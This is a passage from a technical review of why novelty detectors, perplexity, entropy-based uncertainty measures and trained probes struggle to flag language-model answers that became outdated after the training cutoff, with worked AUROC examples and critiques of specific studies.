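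| Familiar texts | Unfamiliar texts | Main shift | Perplexity | Classifier confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short film reviews | Yelp business reviews | Background | 0.987 | 0.575 |
| Short film reviews | Longer film reviews | Background | 0.979 | 0.662 |
| Five news categories | 36 other news categories | Semantic | 0.602 | 0.789 |
| Four Wikipedia categories | Ten other categories | Semantic | 0.754 | 0.888 |

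Perplexity separated the Yelp reviews from the film reviews almost perfectly. But the classifier, trained only on film reviews, judged whether a review was positive slightly more accurately on Yelp (94.4%) than on film reviews (93.8%), so the unfamiliar reviews caused no extra errors. The governor question is the opposite case, because it looks familiar but the model answers it incorrectly.

#### What an oracle could detect

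Li, Lu and colleagues argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) that the distance between embeddings shows whether an input has unusual features, not whether it comes from a new distribution. The experiments discussed here are about images, but the reasoning also applies to text.

In a small demonstration, the group trained an image classifier on airplanes, cats and trucks, and tried to use the Mahalanobis distance to detect pictures of dogs, which were not in the training data. The AUROC was 0.537, barely better than guessing. A classifier can tell cats from airplanes and trucks without learning anything that separates cats from dogs, so the embeddings of the dogs overlapped with those of the cats.

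Li and colleagues also estimated how well any detector could do with the same embeddings. They trained what they call an oracle, a linear classifier that learns from labelled examples of both familiar and unfamiliar images, which a real detector wouldn't have. They tested it on four models trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. It couldn't fully separate the more difficult unfamiliar images from the familiar ones. They treat the remaining error as one that no distance measure can remove, although a more flexible oracle might reduce it.

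Part of the remaining error came from irrelevant directions in the embeddings. Keeping only the most useful directions raised the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance by more than 10 percentage points on average. But choosing them required examples of the unfamiliar images, and the best directions for one set of images worsened detection on others.

On undated changed-fact questions, even an oracle trained on labelled examples from before and after the change would have an AUROC of 0.5. The governor question has the same wording in 2021 and 2026, so a given model computes the same embedding for both. Pictures of dogs and cats differ in their pixels, so a model with broader training could learn to separate them.

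### Prompts that contain a date

The second premise fails when a question includes a year. Before 2024, few people asked "Who was the governor of Pennsylvania in 2024?", so a detector might give it a higher novelty score than the same question about 2018. Research on a closely related problem suggests that comparing the year with the model's cutoff may work better.

Membership inference is the task of determining whether a text was in a model's training data, often from the probabilities the model assigns to the text's words. Researchers have frequently tested methods for this on texts from before and after a cutoff. For example, the WikiMIA dataset uses Wikipedia pages about events before 2017 as the training texts and pages about events from 2023 onwards as the new texts.

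The best published method correctly identified 43.2% of WikiMIA's training texts while wrongly labelling 5% of the new texts as training texts. *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (Das, Zhang and Tramèr, 2024) describes a program that doesn't use the model. It extracts every date in a text and checks whether the latest one is before 2023. At the same false positive rate, it identified 52.3% of the training texts. A classifier that used only which words occurred in each text identified 94.7%.

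Methods of this kind beat the best published result on all eight datasets the group examined. The advantage was smallest where the time gap was smallest. In a dataset of scientific papers from February and March 2023, on either side of a cutoff, the best model-based method identified only 2.5% of the training papers at a false positive rate of 1%. Guessing would identify 1%, and a short list of telltale words identified 2.7%. Even papers one month apart differed in wording. The March papers were about 25 times as likely to mention GPT-4, released on 14 March, or to contain a formatting term from a conference with a deadline that month.

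A novelty detector that separates old articles from new ones may rely on dates and topical words. A long article contains many of these, but a six-word question may contain none, so high scores on articles are weak evidence that a detector would work on questions.

The years mentioned in questions can also inflate the results of methods trained to find changed facts. Every question that Elbadry and colleagues used contains a year between 2010 and 2026, and the changed facts were concentrated in questions about years after the cutoff, so a probe could do well partly by detecting the year. When they trained and tested their probes only on questions about years after the cutoff, the AUROC fell by an average of 0.07.

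A question can also mention a year after the cutoff when its answer hasn't changed. A model with a September 2022 cutoff can correctly answer "Who was the governor of Texas in 2024?" because Greg Abbott held that office in both years. A detector that responds to the year would flag both this question and the Pennsylvania question, which also mentions 2024.

The system prompt may supply today's date even when the user doesn't, so the full prompt can differ before and after the change. But the same date precedes every question asked that day, including those about capital cities and the boiling point of water. If the date raises all their scores by about the same amount, the detector has only measured how much time has passed.

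### Names from after the cutoff

Novelty detection works best on questions that contain a name that isn't in the model's training data, such as "Claude Fable 5.1" for a model from 2022. Hardly anyone could have asked such a question before the cutoff, so the same-question argument doesn't apply.

In *Mind the Gap*, Lazaridou, Kuncoro and colleagues (2021) measured how much new words affect perplexity. They trained a small language model on news published up to September 2017 and tested it on articles from 2018 and 2019. For comparison, they trained a second model of the same design on the same amount of text, some of it from those two years.

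Overall, the later articles were only slightly harder to predict for the older model than for the second model. Their perplexities were 22.45 and 21.11, a difference of about 6%. On a larger collection of news, the difference was 16%. Most of the wording in the later articles was evidently still familiar to the older model.

New words were much harder to predict. The group identified 287 words that were common in the test articles but absent or much rarer in the training text, such as "Novichok", the nerve agent used in a 2018 poisoning in England. The older model's perplexity on these words was about 110, compared with 22 on all words. Some of that gap may arise because even names the model has learned are harder to predict than words like "the".

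The first time one of these words appeared in an article, its perplexity was 695. The second time, it fell to 76 if the first mention was still in the model's context, because the model could copy the word. A prompt that repeats an unfamiliar name several times may therefore have a lower average perplexity than one that mentions it once.

The older model also did badly on the names of politicians whose positions had changed, such as Mike Pompeo, who became American secretary of state in April 2018. Perplexity can reveal a changed fact when the text states the new fact, so the phrase "Secretary of State Mike Pompeo" would have high perplexity under a model trained on text from 2017. But high perplexity wouldn't flag the question "Who is the secretary of state?", because the question leaves out the name that has changed.

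#### Signals for known and unknown names

A model may also have internal signals that indicate whether it has learned anything about a name. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for these signals using sparse autoencoders, which split a model's activations into many separate signals, only a few of which are active at once.

They asked models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. An entity counted as known if the model gave at least two of its attributes correctly, and as unknown if it got all of them wrong. They then searched for signals that were active on the last token of known names but rarely on that of unknown ones, or the reverse. One pair of signals distinguished known from unknown entities across all four types. In Gemma 2 2B, for example, the "known" signal responds to the Beatles song "Yellow Submarine" and the "unknown" signal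 to the invented title "Turquoise Submarine".

The group also tested the signals on 283 songs released after August 2024, which the models should not have learned about:

| Model | "Unknown" signal active | "Known" signal active |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 76% | 13.4% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 55% | 22% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 53% | 6% |

The signals differ in the expected direction, but in the two Gemma models the "unknown" signal was inactive for nearly half of the songs. Song titles are a hard test because they are often made up of ordinary words, and some may have appeared in the training data for other reasons.

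These signals differ from perplexity. Their correlation with the probability of the current token was never above 0.07 across a large sample of web text. They also affect whether the model answers. When Ferrando and colleagues artificially increased the "unknown" signal in the chat version of Gemma 2 2B, the model refused nearly all of 100 questions about unknown entities. The same intervention could make it refuse a question about a well-known basketball player.

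An "unknown" signal can be active for an old name that the model knows little about, as well as for a new one. Leo Barnhorst played professional basketball around 1950, but Gemma 2 2B has not learned enough about him to answer questions. The difference hardly matters for a system that has to decide whether to search, since a search would be useful for either kind of name.

#### When a familiar name leads to a wrong answer

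*On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, by Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2025), describes a similar mechanism in the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku. A group of "can't answer" signals is active by default whenever a user asks something, and signals for known names suppress it. When asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, the model answers "Basketball". For Michael Batkin, an unfamiliar name, it responds that it can't find a record of him. When the researchers artificially activated the "known" signals, the model named a seemingly random sport for Batkin.

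The mechanism can fail when a name is familiar but the answer isn't. The model named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks" as a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who did not write it. Several "known" signals were active, apparently because the model recognised Karpathy's name. When the researchers suppressed these signals strongly enough, the model declined to answer.

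This evidence comes from a few selected examples. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their method gives satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they try, and their interventions had to be quite strong. They conclude that the signals they found are only part of the explanation.

If the mechanism is general, it makes outdated answers more likely. "Pennsylvania" is a familiar name, which should suppress the default refusal, and the model has also strongly learned an answer. The question "By how many points did Josh Shapiro beat Doug Mastriano?" is closer to the Karpathy case, because the training data of a model from September 2022 includes both names but not the margin. Neither group tested questions like these.

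### Kinds of question that change often

A novelty detector could also seem to work because questions about facts that change tend to look different from questions about facts that don't. For example, questions about football coaches might have embeddings far from most of the reference texts. The detector would then flag many questions whose answers were outdated, but it would also flag the same questions when their answers were still current.

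This can produce a high AUROC. Suppose a test has 100 questions about evergreen facts and 100 about mutable facts, and 30 of the mutable facts have changed. A detector gives every mutable question a score of 1 and every evergreen question a score of 0. Each of the 30 changed facts then scores higher than the 100 evergreen facts and ties with the 70 mutable facts that haven't changed:

AUROC = (100 × 1 + 70 × 0.5) / 170 ≈ 0.79

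The detector has no information about which facts changed, but its AUROC still looks good. If the test included only the 100 mutable questions, the AUROC would drop to 0.5, which is chance level.

That restriction may still not be enough. Some mutable facts change faster than others. For example, football clubs replace their coaches more often than states replace their governors. If questions about coaches have higher novelty scores, the detector could do better than chance among mutable facts. A stricter test would use questions of one kind, such as who coaches a given club, and compare those whose answers have changed since the cutoff with those whose answers haven't.

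Changeable facts also don't necessarily look less familiar than stable ones. News articles constantly discuss presidents and prime ministers, so questions about them may be closer to the reference texts than questions about a stable but obscure fact, such as the depth of a small lake. A novelty detector would score below 0.5 on a test made up of such questions.

### Detectors that also score the answer

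Distance measures can also be applied to a model's answer, and one such method has predicted errors quite well. Earlier attempts averaged the embeddings of all the tokens in an answer and measured how far that average was from a centre. Vazhentsev and colleagues tested these earlier versions on eleven datasets and found that they mostly worked no better than rejecting answers at random.

The group's own method works on individual tokens. It collects answers that the model got right and fits a centre and covariance matrix to their token embeddings, separately for each layer. For a new answer, it measures each token's distance from the centre in each layer and averages the distances within the layer. A linear regression trained on graded answers then combines the layer averages into one score. Some versions also include the probability of the answer.

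The paper evaluates the scores by rejecting the riskiest answers first and measuring how much the quality of the rest improves. The measure is 0 for random rejection and 1 for perfect rejection. For Llama 3.1 8B, a version that combined relative distances with the answer's probability scored 0.816 on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, compared with 0.405 for the probability alone. On TriviaQA, the two were almost equal, at 0.702 and 0.687.

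Part of this success depends on having graded answers from the same kind of task. When the group trained the method on other datasets, its score on MMLU fell to 0.681. On TruthfulQA, which asks about common misconceptions, the score fell from 0.353 to 0.122, below the 0.277 for probability alone.

These results show that distances can help find wrong answers, but the eleven datasets contain few facts that have changed. Jiang and colleagues classed only 2.2% of the questions in TriviaQA as time-sensitive. The same-question argument also still applies, because a model that always chooses the most likely next token answers "Tom Wolf" with the same embeddings before and after Shapiro takes office. If the model chooses tokens partly at random, its answers vary, but the possible answers and their scores stay the same. Training the regression on answers graded after the change could alter the score,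 but the new information would then come from the grades.

Distance measures did worse in a broader comparison. In *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?*, Agnimo, Korba and colleagues (2026) tested 46 ways of estimating a model's uncertainty on four tasks and three models. The Mahalanobis distance and its relative version were each among the five worst methods in ten of the twelve combinations of task and model.

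One of the tasks asked about entities that don't exist, which should favor a novelty detector. But each of the two distances avoided the bottom five in only two combinations of model and task, so even on this task each was in the bottom five for at least one of the three models. The models were fairly old and had at most 13 billion parameters.

Agnimo and colleagues suggest that a fabricated answer may have a typical embedding because it comes from the same model as the correct answers. An outdated answer should look even less unusual, because it was correct when people wrote the training text and the model learned it the same way as answers that are still true.

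A search found no direct test of distance detectors on changed-fact questions. Elbadry and colleagues compared many detection methods on such questions, but did not include a distance measure or prompt perplexity. They also gave identical prompts to pairs of models when a fact had changed between the two models' cutoffs. A detector that embeds every prompt with the same separate model would give each prompt the same score whichever model answers, even though only the older model's stored fact is out of date.

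## Why uncertainty measures pass outdated answers

A detector can also check how certain the model is of its answer. *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Kang, Bakman and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual procedure, which is to compute an uncertainty score and flag the answer if the score exceeds a threshold. This can catch guesses, because a model that lacks knowledge tends to spread its probability over many possible answers. But a model whose training data ends in September 2022 learned from years of consistent text that Tom Wolf governs Pennsylvania, so its uncertainty can be low even though the answer is now wrong.

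### Token entropy and semantic entropy

**Token entropy** measures how widely a model spreads its probability over the possible next tokens v:

H = −Σ p(v) ln p(v)

The entropy is 0 if one token has all the probability and ln 10, or about 2.3, if ten tokens are equally likely. If "Tom" has probability 0.9 and two other tokens have 0.05 each, the entropy is about 0.39.

Those two other tokens might be "Thomas" and "Governor", which could also begin an answer that names Wolf. Token entropy counts such differences in wording as uncertainty. Semantic entropy is meant to ignore them. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, compute it in three steps:

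1. Sample several answers to the same question. Their main experiments used ten.
2. Group the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, which a second language model judges.
3. Add up the probabilities of the answers in each group c to get P(c), scaled so that the groups sum to 1, and compute the entropy over the groups.

SE = −Σ P(c) ln P(c)

If the model's probabilities are unavailable, P(c) can be the share of the samples that fall into group c.

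Semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790 at detecting wrong answers across 30 combinations of tasks and models, compared with 0.691 for an entropy measure that ignores meaning. Agnimo and colleagues found that most uncertainty measures predicted errors moderately or strongly on short factual questions, but no measure was reliable on all four of their tasks.

### When every sample gives the same answer

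Suppose someone asks the 2022 model ten times who governs Pennsylvania. The table shows the semantic entropy for three possible outcomes, using each answer's share of the samples as its probability.

| Ten sampled answers | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|
| Wolf ten times | 0 |
| Wolf six times, Shapiro three times, Mastriano once | 0.90 |
| Ten different names | 2.30 |

In the first outcome, all ten answers are wrong, but their entropy is 0, the lowest possible value. The entropy is also 0 if the model correctly answers "Harrisburg" all ten times when asked for the state's capital, so no entropy threshold can flag the wrong answer and pass the correct one.

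This can happen even when the model assigns the answer a probability below 100%. If each sample has a 95% chance of naming Wolf, all ten will do so about 60% of the time. Drawing more samples would reveal the remaining uncertainty, but it would reveal just as much for correct answers with the same probability.

Farquhar and colleagues designed semantic entropy to detect errors that vary with the random seed. In one of their examples, a model asked which protein a cancer drug targets sometimes gives the right variant and sometimes a wrong one. They state that the method is not suited to consistent errors learned from the training data.

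Researchers often distinguish uncertainty caused by noise in the data from uncertainty caused by the model's lack of knowledge. By September 2022, the text about Pennsylvania's governor was consistent and plentiful. Kang and colleagues count a mismatch between the training data and later data as lack of knowledge, so an ideal measure would allow for the chance of a new governor. The entropy of the model's answer might not reflect that chance, because it mainly reflects how the training text would continue.

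In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied errors that a model repeats. They called an error self-consistent if 15 random samples all had the same meaning as the model's most likely answer. The table gives the range of AUROCs across four models and two datasets, one of trivia and one of science questions.

| Measure | Repeated errors | Varying errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.36–0.54 | 0.82–0.92 |
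| Probability of the answer | 0.46–0.63 | 0.65–0.86 |
| Model's own rating of its answer | 0.53–0.75 | 0.67–0.85 |

The low scores for semantic entropy were almost inevitable because these errors were selected for their lack of variation. The other two rows are better evidence, because those measures don't depend on sampling the same answer repeatedly, and they also got worse.

Larger models made far fewer errors that varied between samples, but about as many that stayed the same. A second model often helped detect the repeated errors. For example, Llama 3.1 70B consistently repeated only 9.6% of those made by Qwen2.5 14B. This would probably work less well for outdated answers unless the second model had a later cutoff, because two models with similar cutoffs have both learned "Tom Wolf".

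### Entropy of outdated answers

Few trivia or science questions have answers that change, but Elbadry and colleagues measured entropy on answers that were outdated. They asked six small models 3,511 questions about 1,342 facts from Wikidata. Each fact has a timeline of its holders, with the exact dates of their tenures, as recorded on 27 April 2026. The models have 2 to 9 billion parameters and cutoffs from September 2022 to June 2024.

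A program compared each answer with the timeline, trying the full name first and then looser matches such as the last name. It counted a fact as changed if the correct holder for the year in the question took over after the model's cutoff. These are the results for three of the models:

| Fact and answer | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged, correct | 279 | 538 | 763 |
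| Unchanged, names a holder who left before the cutoff | 130 | 335 | 545 |
| Unchanged, other wrong answer | 1,611 | 2,059 | 1,907 |
| Changed, names a holder who left before the cutoff | 190 | 76 | 71 |
| Changed, names the holder at the cutoff | 165 | 81 | 56 |
| Changed, names nobody on the timeline | 864 | 332 | 135 |
| Other or excluded | 272 | 90 | 34 |

The average entropy was 1.12 for correct answers, 1.99 for outdated ones and 2.93 for fabricated ones. With natural logarithms, these values correspond to choosing among about 3, 7 and 19 equally likely tokens.

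However, the figure for outdated answers covers only holders who left before the cutoff, such as Thomas Tuchel at Paris Saint-Germain. The paper reports no entropy for answers like "Tom Wolf", which name the holder at the cutoff. Llama 2's training text covered a period when Paris Saint-Germain had two later coaches, so the model may have split probability between their names and Tuchel's. Wolf had no successor at the cutoff, so the entropy of such answers may well be lower than 1.99.

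Elbadry and colleagues then flagged every answer with an entropy above the 80th percentile. On average, 55% of the outdated answers passed, and 31% had a lower entropy than the median correct answer. If entropy were unrelated to whether an answer was outdated, these figures would have been about 80% and 50%. Entropy therefore helps identify outdated answers, but a filter that misses more than half of them is of limited use.

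If the entropies of correct and outdated answers followed bell curves of the same width, the second figure, 31%, would imply an AUROC of roughly 0.64. The share of outdated answers that passed varied by model, from 37% for Llama 3.1 to 72% for Qwen 2.5, which gave only 18 outdated answers.

### Are these methods blind "by construction"?

The paper makes a stronger claim, that any method based on signals of correctness or uncertainty is "blind to drift by construction". Drift here means that a fact has changed since training. To test this, the group used existing methods to separate changed from unchanged facts, on questions about years after each model's cutoff. The mean AUROCs of all these methods were between 0.49 and 0.57, including:

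| Method | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|
| Token entropy | 0.53 |
| Semantic entropy, ten samples | 0.54 |
| Length of the answer | 0.54 |
| SAPLMA, a probe for whether a statement is true | 0.53 |
| CCS, a probe found without labelled examples | 0.54 |
| Probe that predicts semantic entropy | 0.57 |

The highest mean is largely due to one model, Gemma 2 2B, on which that probe scored 0.75. It scored 0.53 to 0.55 on the other five. A probe that the group trained specifically to recognise changed facts averaged 0.89.

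These AUROCs seem to conflict with the clear differences in average entropy, probably because the two measures compare different groups. The averages compare correct, outdated and fabricated answers, while the AUROCs compare changed with unchanged facts, whether or not the model answered correctly. Over all years, Llama 2 answered only 14% of the questions about unchanged facts correctly, and even Gemma 2 9B, the best of the six models, answered only 24% correctly.

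As a simplified example of how much this can matter, suppose every correct answer has an entropy of 1, every answer naming a former holder has 2, and every other wrong answer has 3. The proportions below are close to Llama 2's.

| Entropy | Changed facts | Unchanged facts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (correct) | 0 | 15 |
| 2 (former holder) | 30 | 5 |
| 3 (other wrong answer) | 70 | 80 |

There are 10,000 ways to pair a changed fact with an unchanged one. The changed fact has the higher entropy in 30 × 15 + 70 × 20 = 1,850 pairs, and the two tie in 30 × 5 + 70 × 80 = 5,750. With ties counting as half,

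AUROC = (1,850 + 5,750/2) / 10,000 ≈ 0.47

Entropy looks useless here, even though it separates the 30 outdated answers from the 15 correct ones perfectly.

The counts behind this example include questions about years before the cutoff, which the AUROC comparison excludes, so the real mix may have been different. But the unchanged group must still have contained many uncertain answers. If it had consisted mostly of correct answers with an average entropy near 1.12, token entropy should have scored well above 0.53.

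The paper also uses geometry to argue that uncertainty measures can't detect change. The group trained separate probes for change, correctness and uncertainty. Each probe reads the model's activations along one direction, and the three directions were almost at right angles to each other. From this, the paper concludes that signals of correctness and uncertainty can't contain information about change.

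That doesn't follow, because scores along two perpendicular directions can still be correlated across real answers, as the paper acknowledges. It reports that for Mistral 7B, the correctness probe separates changed from unchanged facts with an AUROC of 0.71.

The group also computed simpler directions, each the difference between the average activations of two sets of answers. The direction for change overlapped with the one for uncertainty in all six models, with cosines from 0.09 to 0.60, where 0 means a right angle and 1 means the same direction. The near-chance AUROCs are therefore a finding about these models and questions rather than a result of how the methods were designed.

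A model's entropy on an undated question is the same before and after the correct answer changes, because neither the model nor the question has changed. Novelty detectors have the same limit.

Entropy can respond to the passage of time if the training text has dates. Dhingra and colleagues trained a model on news articles from 2010 to 2018, with the year written in front of each text, and then prompted it with later years. Its entropy rose fastest for facts that change frequently, while an ordinary baseline's entropy stayed flat. They call this evidence qualitative, and it concerns how likely an answer is to have changed by a given year, not whether it has changed.

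### A fairer comparison

Tan and colleagues compared repeated and varying errors more fairly. They built one set for each type, and both sets had the same number of errors and the same number of correct answers. The type with the lower AUROC is harder to detect.

A similar test for changed facts would include only questions for which the model names the person who held the post at its training cutoff. Asked who was governor in 2024, for example, Llama 2 might name Tom Wolf for Pennsylvania, who had been replaced, and Greg Abbott for Texas, who was still in office. The test would compare outdated answers with current ones separately for each kind of post. Fabricated answers would be excluded, so the AUROC would show whether entropy separates the two groups.

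The result would probably still be close to 0.5, because both names were correct at the cutoff and the model learned them from the same kind of text. Entropy might be slightly higher for posts that change hands often, but Pletenev and colleagues found only weak correlations between uncertainty and whether an answer can change. So Elbadry and colleagues may be right that entropy can't detect an outdated answer like "Tom Wolf", although their comparison doesn't establish it.

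The data include some of the answers such a test would need, but not many. Between 19 (Qwen 2.5) and 165 (Llama 2) of each model's answers name a holder who was current at the cutoff but has since been replaced.

Entropy can still be worth measuring if the aim is to catch wrong answers of any kind, because fabricated answers had the highest average entropy.

### How outdated and fabricated answers form

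Elbadry and colleagues also looked inside the models to find out why output confidence fails. Each layer of a language model adds to the scores of the possible next tokens, and the final scores determine the probabilities. The group measured how much each layer's MLP, a part that researchers associate with recalling facts, contributed to the score of the token the model chose. They then compared the pattern across layers for outdated and fabricated answers.

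The correlation between the two patterns ranged from 0.82 to 0.997 across the six models, and the same layer contributed most for both kinds of answer. The paper concludes that the model commits to both in the same way, which is why its confidence can't be used to distinguish them.

The correlation supports only part of that conclusion. It suggests that the same layers produce both kinds of answer, so there is no sign of a separate process for making up names. But correlation compares the shapes of two patterns and ignores their size. If three layers contribute 1, 2 and 4 to one answer and 0.5, 1 and 2 to another, the correlation is exactly 1, even though the first answer receives twice as much support. The model's confidence does differ between the two kinds of answer, with average entropies of 1.99 and 2.93.

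The analysis also leaves out correct answers. To explain why outdated answers pass as correct ones, it would have to show that the model produces both in similar ways.

In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) made this kind of comparison, though not specifically with outdated answers. They divided wrong answers by how strongly they depend on the subject of the question. For example, a model may say that Barack Obama was born in Chicago because its training text often mentions the two together, but for an obscure person it may name a city that has hardly any connection to them.

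To sort the errors, the group blocked the flow of information from the subject's name to later tokens and measured how much the output probabilities changed. An error counted as associated if the change was larger than the average for correct answers. Llama 3 8B gave 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 unassociated ones.

The model's internal processing was much the same for associated errors as for correct answers. When the researchers altered the activations at the subject's name or at the last token, the same layers mattered for both. Unassociated errors depended much less on the subject. The sorting method guarantees part of this similarity, but the researchers did not use those two interventions to sort the errors. Detectors had AUROCs of 0.48 to 0.69 on associated errors and 0.86 to 0.93 on unassociated ones.

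The outdated answer "Tom Wolf" should resemble an associated error, since the training text links him to Pennsylvania even more directly than it links Obama to Chicago. The model recalls "Tom Wolf" the same way it recalls facts that are still true, which explains the low uncertainty better than the similarity between outdated and fabricated answers does.

The overlap also makes it harder to train a model to refuse. Cheang and colleagues trained models to refuse one type of error while still giving their correct answers. The models learned to refuse 82% of unassociated errors but only 33% of associated ones.

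## Whether a model's activations show that a fact has changed

Elbadry and colleagues trained a probe that separated changed facts from unchanged ones with an average AUROC of 0.89, on questions where uncertainty measures did little better than guessing. The result is puzzling, because a model's activations depend only on its weights and its prompt, and neither contains a report of what happened after the cutoff. Llama 2 can't have learned that a football club appointed a new coach in 2025. If a probe flags that fact, it must be using other information, and there are several candidates:

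- **Changes known in advance.** Pennsylvania's term limit implied before September 2022 that Tom Wolf would leave office. Pęzik and colleagues kept questions about scheduled events out of LLMLagBench, but Elbadry's group describes no such filter.
- **Typical tenures.** Training text shows that football clubs replace their coaches often and that companies rarely change owners.
- **The year in the question.** The further a year lies beyond the cutoff, the more time there has been for a change.
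- **Training text from after the cutoff.** According to the model card in *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's main training data ends in September 2022, but some of the data for later tuning runs to July 2023. Josh Shapiro became governor in between.
- **The probe's own labels.** The labels come from Wikidata as it stood in April 2026. The probe can learn from them which sorts of fact changed between 2022 and 2026, even though the model has no text about those years.

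The sources other than the late training text can show only that a change is likely or due, so a probe that relies on them is making a forecast.

### How the drift probe works

The group built the probe in five steps:

1. **Label the questions.** Each question asks who holds a post in a given year. It counts as changed for a model if the correct holder for that year took over after the model's cutoff.
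2. **Record the activations.** The model answers, always choosing the most likely token. At the first meaningful token of the answer, the group records the activations after each layer, a list h of a few thousand numbers.
3. **Split the facts.** One fifth of the facts are for testing only. All questions about one fact go to the same side, so the probe can't pass the test by memorising that Pennsylvania's governor changed.
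4. **Train the probe.** The probe multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability p that the fact has changed.
5. **Choose a layer.** The group trains one probe per layer and reports the best.

In symbols, the probe computes

p = σ(w · h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

A total of 0 gives p = 0.5, a total of 4 gives about 0.98, and a total of −4 gives about 0.02. With y = 1 for changed facts and y = 0 for unchanged ones, training looks for the weights w and the constant b that minimise

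average of −[y ln p + (1 − y) ln(1 − p)] + λ Σ |wᵢ|

The first part is large when the probe is confidently wrong. The second penalises large weights, which sets many of them to zero. Reporting the best layer can exaggerate a result, but the effect is small here because the five best layers of each model differed by at most 0.007.

The year in the question is a bigger problem, because only questions about years after the cutoff can have changed answers. The table shows how the AUROC fell when the group trained and tested the probes on those years alone:

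| Model | Assumed cutoff | Years left | AUROC, all years | AUROC, later years only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | September 2022 | 2023–2026 | 0.975 | 0.951 |
| Mistral 7B | September 2023 | 2024–2026 | 0.973 | 0.929 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | December 2023 | 2024–2026 | 0.959 | 0.932 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | June 2024 | 2025–2026 | 0.961 | 0.854 |
| Gemma 2 9B | June 2024 | 2025–2026 | 0.961 | 0.825 |
| Gemma 2 2B | June 2024 | 2025–2026 | 0.942 | 0.844 |

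The layer where probes performed best also changed in five of the six models, so the original probes had been relying partly on different information. In Gemma 2 9B, for example, the best layer moved from 10 to 33.

Even the lower figures are far above those of the existing methods, but those methods had no labels showing whether a fact had changed. SAPLMA, the probe for whether a statement is true, averaged 0.53, and a probe with the same design averaged 0.82 when the group trained it on those labels. Most of the drift probe's advantage therefore comes from its labels.

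### What the year still reveals

The year probably still predicts the label after the earlier years are removed, so it may contribute more than the average drop of 0.07, which Elbadry and colleagues treat as an upper limit.

The paper defines a changed fact in two ways. In the main text, a fact has changed if the holder at the cutoff differs from the holder in April 2026, whatever year the question mentions. In the appendix's labelling procedure, a fact has changed if the holder for the year in the question took over after the cutoff. For example, if a club had the same coach from 2021 until the end of 2024, then under the appendix's rule the questions about 2023 and 2024 are unchanged for Llama 2, and those about 2025 and 2026 are changed. Later years therefore have a larger share of changed answers.

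A probe could combine the year with the kind of post. As an invented example, suppose that a coach has a 50% chance of leaving in any year and a company's owner a 5% chance. For a model with a 2022 cutoff, the shares of questions with a changed answer are:

| Year in the question | Coaches | Owners |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 50% | 5% |
| 2024 | 75% | 10% |
| 2025 | 88% | 14% |
| 2026 | 94% | 19% |

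Suppose also that each of these eight groups has 100 questions, and that a detector scores every question with its group's percentage. The detector's AUROC is about 0.89, the same as the drift probe's average, although the detector has no information about which clubs or companies changed. For a model with a 2024 cutoff, only two later years remain, and the same rates give an AUROC of 0.84.

The real dataset also includes heads of government and company chairs, and its rates of change are surely different. The example shows that a probe can reach an AUROC near 0.9 without any sign in the activations that a particular fact has changed, but it doesn't establish that the real probes work this way. The measured AUROCs fall as fewer years remain, which fits this explanation, but they would also fall if the newer models had too few questions to train a good probe.

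The activations contain the information such a probe needs. Elbadry's group ran pairs of prompts that differed only in the year and copied activations from one run into the other. In the early layers, the year's effect on the answer came from the activations at the year's own position. By the late layers, the effect had moved to the last position before the answer, where copying the activations restored 84% to 100% of it. The probe reads the activations right after that point.

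Models also seem to represent whether a year lies before or after the end of their training text. Van Adrichem and colleagues used their verb-tense test on OLMo 2 7B and found that a single direction in the activations at the year, in layers 4 to 22, controlled the tense. When they replaced the value along this direction with the value from another year, the model switched to the tense that suited that year.

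They didn't look for this direction in any of the six models with drift probes. But one of the six, Llama 3.1 8B, changed tense at April 2023, eight months before its declared cutoff, in a version of the test that included months. So each drift probe could have detected an existing boundary near its own model's cutoff.

A direct way to settle this would be to test only questions about the same year and kind of post, such as coaches in 2025. The paper reports no such result and has no baseline that uses only the year and the kind of post.

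### Former holders of changed and unchanged posts

Elbadry and colleagues ruled out one simpler explanation, that the probe reacts to the name of any former holder. They compared two groups of answers that both named someone who had left the post before the cutoff. In one group the post had changed hands again since the cutoff, and in the other it hadn't.

For former holders, the probe's average score, before conversion to a probability, ranged across models from 1.0 to 4.1 for changed posts and from −2.1 to −5.7 for unchanged ones. Correct answers about unchanged posts averaged −3.1 to −6.3. For Llama 2, the averages for former holders correspond to probabilities of 98% for changed posts and 0.3% for unchanged ones.

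So the name alone doesn't determine the score, but the year and the kind of post could still affect it, because posts whose holder has changed are more often coaching jobs and come more often from questions about later years.

The group also trained a separate probe to distinguish outdated answers from fabricated ones, and its AUROC ranged from 0.89 to 0.995. This result is easier to accept because the distinction doesn't require information from after the cutoff. The training text can show that Thomas Tuchel once coached Paris Saint-Germain and that some other name has no connection with the club. The probe could help a system decide whether a wrong answer was once true. For some models, though, the result rests on very few examples. Qwen 2.5 gave only 18 outdated answers of this type, so a test on a fifth of the facts would contain about four.

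### Identical prompts, different cutoffs

The paper's strongest evidence comes from giving identically worded prompts to models with different cutoffs. For each pair of models, the researchers selected facts that changed between the two cutoffs. The governor of Pennsylvania, for example, changed in January 2023, after Llama 2's cutoff and before Llama 3.1's. Each model's probe then scored the same questions.

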